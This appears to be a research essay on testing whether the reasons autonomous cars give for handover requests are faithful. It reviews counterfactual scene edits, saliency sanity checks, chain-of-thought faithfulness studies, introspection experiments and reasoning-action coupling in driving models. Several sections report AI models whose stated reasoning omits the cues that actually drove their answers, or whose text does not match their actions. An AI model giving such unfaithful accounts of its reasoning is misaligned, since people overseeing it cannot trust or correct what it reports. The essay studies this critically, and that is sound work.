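Even the result for policy D is inconclusive. Suppose fog, faded lines and rain are all present, and any two of them trigger a request. Removing the fog leaves the other two, so the request remains, and adding only fog to a clear scene triggers no request. The test would reject "Fog" even though fog contributed to the original request. Testing every combination would show fog's role, but ten possible causes have 1,024 combinations, each needing its own edited scene.

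Fog also hides things, so to remove it, the editing program has to generate whatever was behind it. If the program fills in open road where there was a lorry, the score may fall because the lorry is gone, and the investigator will attribute the whole drop to the fog's removal.

Unrealistic images are a particular problem when testing uncertainty, because the uncertainty score is supposed to rise when an image is unfamiliar. Artificial fog could push the score over the threshold just by looking unlike real fog, which would wrongly support the message. If real fog is removed clumsily, the traces could keep the score high and wrongly count against the message. Schiller and colleagues ran a related test on their wine and digit data, replacing the inputs that an explanation ranked highest and tracking the change in uncertainty. They blurred the relevant parts of the digit images, but that method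 may not suit fog, because a blurred road looks rather like a foggy one.

One precaution is to make an equally large edit to something irrelevant, such as the clouds, and measure how much the score changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* shows how carefully the edited images must be prepared. Before removing objects from driving scenes, the researchers had five people rate the results of three editing programs. The best averaged 4.61 out of 5, and the others averaged 3.40 and 3.65. The researchers also discarded edits that left traces of the removed object, such as the red glow of a vehicle's tail lights. But people's ratings can't show whether the network processes an edited image as it would a normal one. Fog is also harder to remove than a vehicle because it covers the whole scene.

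A simulator can turn off the fog and leave everything else unchanged, so no editing is needed. But the result applies to the policy's behaviour on simulated images, which may not match its behaviour on the road.

### Explanations that would fit any model

Another test takes less work because it changes the model instead of the scene. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. They compared a trained network's maps with those from a network with random weights and those from a network trained on shuffled labels. If a map barely changes, it cannot explain what the network learned. Some of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without access to the network.

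Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM among the failures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed on that paper's own tasks, in which only one of several objects determined the answer. A method that fails on one task may therefore still work on another.

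A developer could easily run the same check on takeover messages by replacing the policy's weights with random ones and leaving the message program unchanged. If the car still displayed "Roadworks ahead" at the cones, the message would describe the road rather than explain the policy. The separate message program in the low-sun example would fail this check, and so would Wang and Zhou's model, which explains lane-keeping failures without access to the systems' internals. Passing would not show that a message is faithful, since a message can depend on the policy and still give the wrong cause.

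### Reasoning that leaves out its causes

Language models can generate a *chain of thought*, a written line of reasoning, before they answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early tests of whether this text reflects what produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that models could base an answer on a superficial cue in the question while giving reasoning that justified it on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer.

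In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the cue test to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models also left out cues that had influenced them. An unmentioned cue is like the low sun in the driving example, because it changes the outcome while the stated reason is a plausible one that was available anyway.

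Later results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews one study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study used only one kind of cue and one set of questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no planted cues. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and supported each answer with a different argument. Reasoning models were more faithful here too, but not entirely.

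*Lie to Me* also describes work on reasoning that appears faithful but omits key factors. Policy A's stated reason, "Fog," has this flaw because it is true but leaves out the faded lines.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) object that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. The fog test likewise can show that fog raises the score, but not how the network produces that effect. Knowing that fog raises the score seems enough for a driver, who mainly needs to predict the next request, but an engineer trying to fix the policy may need more.

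### Asking a model about its internal state

Another approach is to plant a cause inside the model and see whether the model reports it. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), added patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts and asked whether the model detected an injected "thought". Some trials were controls with no injection, so a model could not succeed by always answering yes. A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), told models that half the trials were controls.

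In Lindsey's experiment, models sometimes detected an injection and correctly named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately detected the injection and named the concept "all caps", so it probably didn't work out the answer from its own earlier words. But it also described the injection as "overly intense", which may be an embellishment that the question encouraged. A single reply can mix a correct report with an invented detail, and readers can't tell which is which from the wording.

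A model's stated confidence has been a weak guide to its actual uncertainty. *MetaFaith* (2025) compared how decisively models worded their answers with their underlying confidence, which researchers estimate by sampling repeatedly and checking how often the answers conflict. Random decisiveness would score about 0.5 on the study's scale. Without special instructions, models scored about 0.5 or lower, often giving firm answers when they were very uncertain. Better prompts raised scores by up to 0.2. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the best current models at 0.5 to 0.7.

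Software can also measure a model's uncertainty from its internal state instead of relying on the model's own report. *U-Space* (2026) does this for language models by comparing the internal state at each word with a small set of directions that represent different sources of uncertainty. Unlike a single score, this shows where in the text the uncertainty arises.

### Stated reasons in driving models

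*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* contains the most direct tests of reasoning in driving models so far. The researchers kept the images fixed, changed the model's written reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model plan a path. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because any change of wording can shift the path a little. They also checked whether the path planned from the unedited reasoning ended on the side given in that reasoning.

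The table shows results for three models on the same real driving events. Each effect is expressed as a percentage of how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path ended on the stated side | 66 of 74 | 59 of 121 | 71 of 155 |
| Effect of changing the stated decision | 1–10% | 2–15% | 14–19% |
| Effect of deleting the text | 26% | 7% | 0.2% |

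AutoVLA's text usually matched its path but had little effect on it. The path moved more when the text was missing than when the text gave a different decision. The text and path probably agree because the model derives both from the same images. Changing the text moved the path more in Alpamayo-1.5 than in AutoVLA, but the direction stated in Alpamayo-1.5's text matched its path no more often than chance. Some of these mismatches may come from the measurement, since a car that nudges right on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left. Even so, a reader could not use the text to predict which way the car would go.

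The researchers also removed the object that each model gave as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. This is the closest existing experiment to the fog test. The new text never cited the missing object, which is encouraging, but a program that only described the scene would pass too. The path didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

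Training can make a model's stated reasoning match its path more closely. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* reports that rewarding a small version of the model only for better reasoning raised its reasoning grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But agreement between reasoning and path, as judged by simple rules, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, so the explanations became more plausible but less faithful. Adding a reward for agreement raised the agreement score to 0.85 and also made the paths more accurate. This score is not comparable with the figures in the table because both the model and the measure differ.

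Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that agreement between a policy's stated reasons and its path is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A policy can choose its path without using the text and still generate text that fits. They trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links, including whether the description matches the scene and whether the path carries out the justification. A driving model trained with this critic passed all five checks in 61.4% of test scenes from Germany, compared with 43.4% for one trained only on path accuracy. The critic-trained model's path error was about 4% higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results, so some of the gain may reflect how that one model judges.

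The team then used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. The new model responded properly in both its text and its path in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper's abstract reports this as a "1.6×" improvement, but the difference is about five scenes compared with three. The low totals are more informative than the difference between them, though none of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so the editing may have caused some failures.

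A model also has to identify causes before it can report them. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions such as whether a car would still have driven on if the green light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models trained for driving scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than general models with the same language component. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with accuracy in planning paths for the altered scenes, though a sample of 13 models would reveal only a strong correlation.

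### How far the language-model findings carry over

Evidence that language models' stated reasoning is unfaithful applies to driving policies more readily than evidence that it is faithful. A language model has to produce its answer as text that follows its reasoning, whereas the Alpamayo models can generate a driving path without relying on their reasoning text. If a language model's reasoning can still be unfaithful, a driving model's reasoning deserves at least as much suspicion.

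The evidence for introspection is less likely to apply to driving models. It comes from large general models, and some others Lindsey tested detected injections less often than Claude Opus 4.1. Driving models are much smaller because they have to run in the car within about a tenth of a second. Their training also may not cover handovers. Nvidia's labelling scheme for Alpamayo-R1 has 15 driving decisions, from following a vehicle to pulling over, but no takeover request.

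Many driving policies generate no text, so findings about written reasoning don't apply to them. Adebayo's checks are more relevant to these policies, because a highlighted image region is also a stated reason. When a policy does write out its reasoning, that reasoning may play no part in a handover request triggered by an ensemble or a novelty detector.

### Making the reason the trigger

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The idea is attractive for handovers. Suppose a car follows a written rule to request a takeover when visibility falls below 40 metres, the limit in Matsuo's simulated car, and the screen shows "Visibility below 40 metres". No second process has to reconstruct the reason, and an investigator can compare the rule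 with the recorded measurement. Carmakers are unlikely to replace their learned driving policies, but they could add a rule-based monitor that decides when to hand over.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still needs proof. A monitor's weak point is likely to be its measurement. If a network estimates visibility from camera images, a dirty lens might produce a reading of 30 metres on a clear day. The message would faithfully report that this reading triggered the handover, but the reading itself would be wrong.

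The monitor's explanation is also faithful only about its own trigger. "Visibility below 40 metres" explains why the car made the request, but not whether or why the policy would have failed. The policy might have driven safely at 30 metres on a freshly painted road. Low sun might be the condition that makes it fail, even though a rule about fog triggers the request. If no rule covers the actual problem, such as a strange row of cones, the monitor won't make a request.

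This matters less to a driver than it may seem, because the driver needs to predict takeover requests, which the rule determines. Engineers need to know about the policy's own failures. They could run the policy in a simulator without the monitor and count how often it failed when no rule was triggered, and how often it coped when one was.

### Accepting reasons that pass the tests

Interpretable monitors cover only the problems their designers specified. Post hoc reasons can cover the rest, and developers can test thousands of them before the car goes on sale. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring whether explanations are faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

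A developer might find that "Fog" passes the removal test on motorways but often fails in cities, and display it only on motorways. The number of tests needed is manageable. If 1% of the messages were wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen ones would all pass is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So 300 passes in a row would be fairly good evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, provided the edited images are realistic.

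Those 300 scenes are a useful test only if they resemble the ones the car will meet. When a policy has high epistemic uncertainty, the scene is probably unlike anything the developer collected, so the test results are least relevant when an explanation is most needed. Testing works better for familiar causes such as fog, rain and glare.

### Reasoning before acting

The best argument for training a policy to reason before it chooses a path is that the reasoning can then affect the choice. Nvidia's reasoning model drove off the road in 11% of difficult simulated scenarios, compared with 17% for a version that produced only paths. If the text improves the driving, either the path depends on the text or training on the text improved the rest of the network. Generating the reasoning took 70 milliseconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 2.3 metres.

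Those two possibilities have very different implications for faithfulness, and a better driving score is consistent with both. Rewarding agreement between the text and the path also means that agreement is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. A policy can earn the reward by generating text that matches a path it would have chosen anyway. Researchers would still have to edit the text and check whether the path changes to match.

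A developer could program the car to request a handover whenever the model wrote that it could not continue, and to show the driver that sentence. The sentence would then trigger the request in the same sense as a written rule. But it would still be unclear what caused the model to write "fog", for example, and the tests of stated confidence suggest that such a sentence would be an unreliable trigger.

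### Reporting only the uncertainty and the place

The software could also display a less specific message, such as "System uncertain". If it does so whenever the score crosses the threshold, the message is true by construction. The score should trigger the message directly, without a language model, because such models' wording follows their confidence only loosely. Adding a location, as in "System uncertain: cones on the left", shows the driver where to look, and cues of this kind are among the better supported by evidence.

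Pointing to a place is still a claim about the cause, and it needs its own test. If replacing the cones with ordinary road leaves the score unchanged, the message pointed to the wrong place. Fog and low sun don't have a single place, so for them the driver would see only "System uncertain", which would teach the driver little about when to expect the next request.

A slightly bolder version would add what the system is uncertain about. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a robot's single confidence score can hide whether the uncertainty concerns an object, the effect of an action or a change in the scene. It calls for systems that track the sources of their uncertainty so they can identify what further evidence would resolve it. A car that did this could display "Unsure which lane is open", which identifies the uncertain prediction without stating a cause.

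### The missing experiment

A limited search of research papers found no direct test of whether the reason a system gives for an uncertainty-triggered handover is the real one. Three experiments each cover part of the problem. Schiller and colleagues tested explanations of uncertainty, but on wine and handwritten-digit data. The object-removal study used driving models but measured paths instead of uncertainty. Pohland and Tomlin knew the true cause of their classifier's low confidence because they had introduced that cause themselves, but the classifier only recognised road signs.

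The closest proposal is Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes's *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling* (2020). Their system would simulate many possible futures and group those with similar outcomes. If a likely group had a bad outcome, the system would find the shortest combination of conditions that described the group and give it to the driver as the reason. They planned to compare a general alarm with messages that named the object, its direction or both. They would have measured avoided crashes and how helpful drivers found the message, so even a good result would not have shown that the reasons were faithful.

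Researchers could test faithfulness directly with existing tools: a driving policy that requests a handover at a fixed uncertainty threshold, a program that states a reason for each request, and a simulator that can switch fog, glare, rain and worn markings on and off separately. For each request, they would remove the stated cause, then remove an unstated one as a control, and record how often only removing the stated cause stopped the request. Repeating the test with a randomised policy would show how many of the reasons came from the scene alone. An unfamiliar layout would be the hardest cause to include, because removing it would require retraining the policy on similar layouts.
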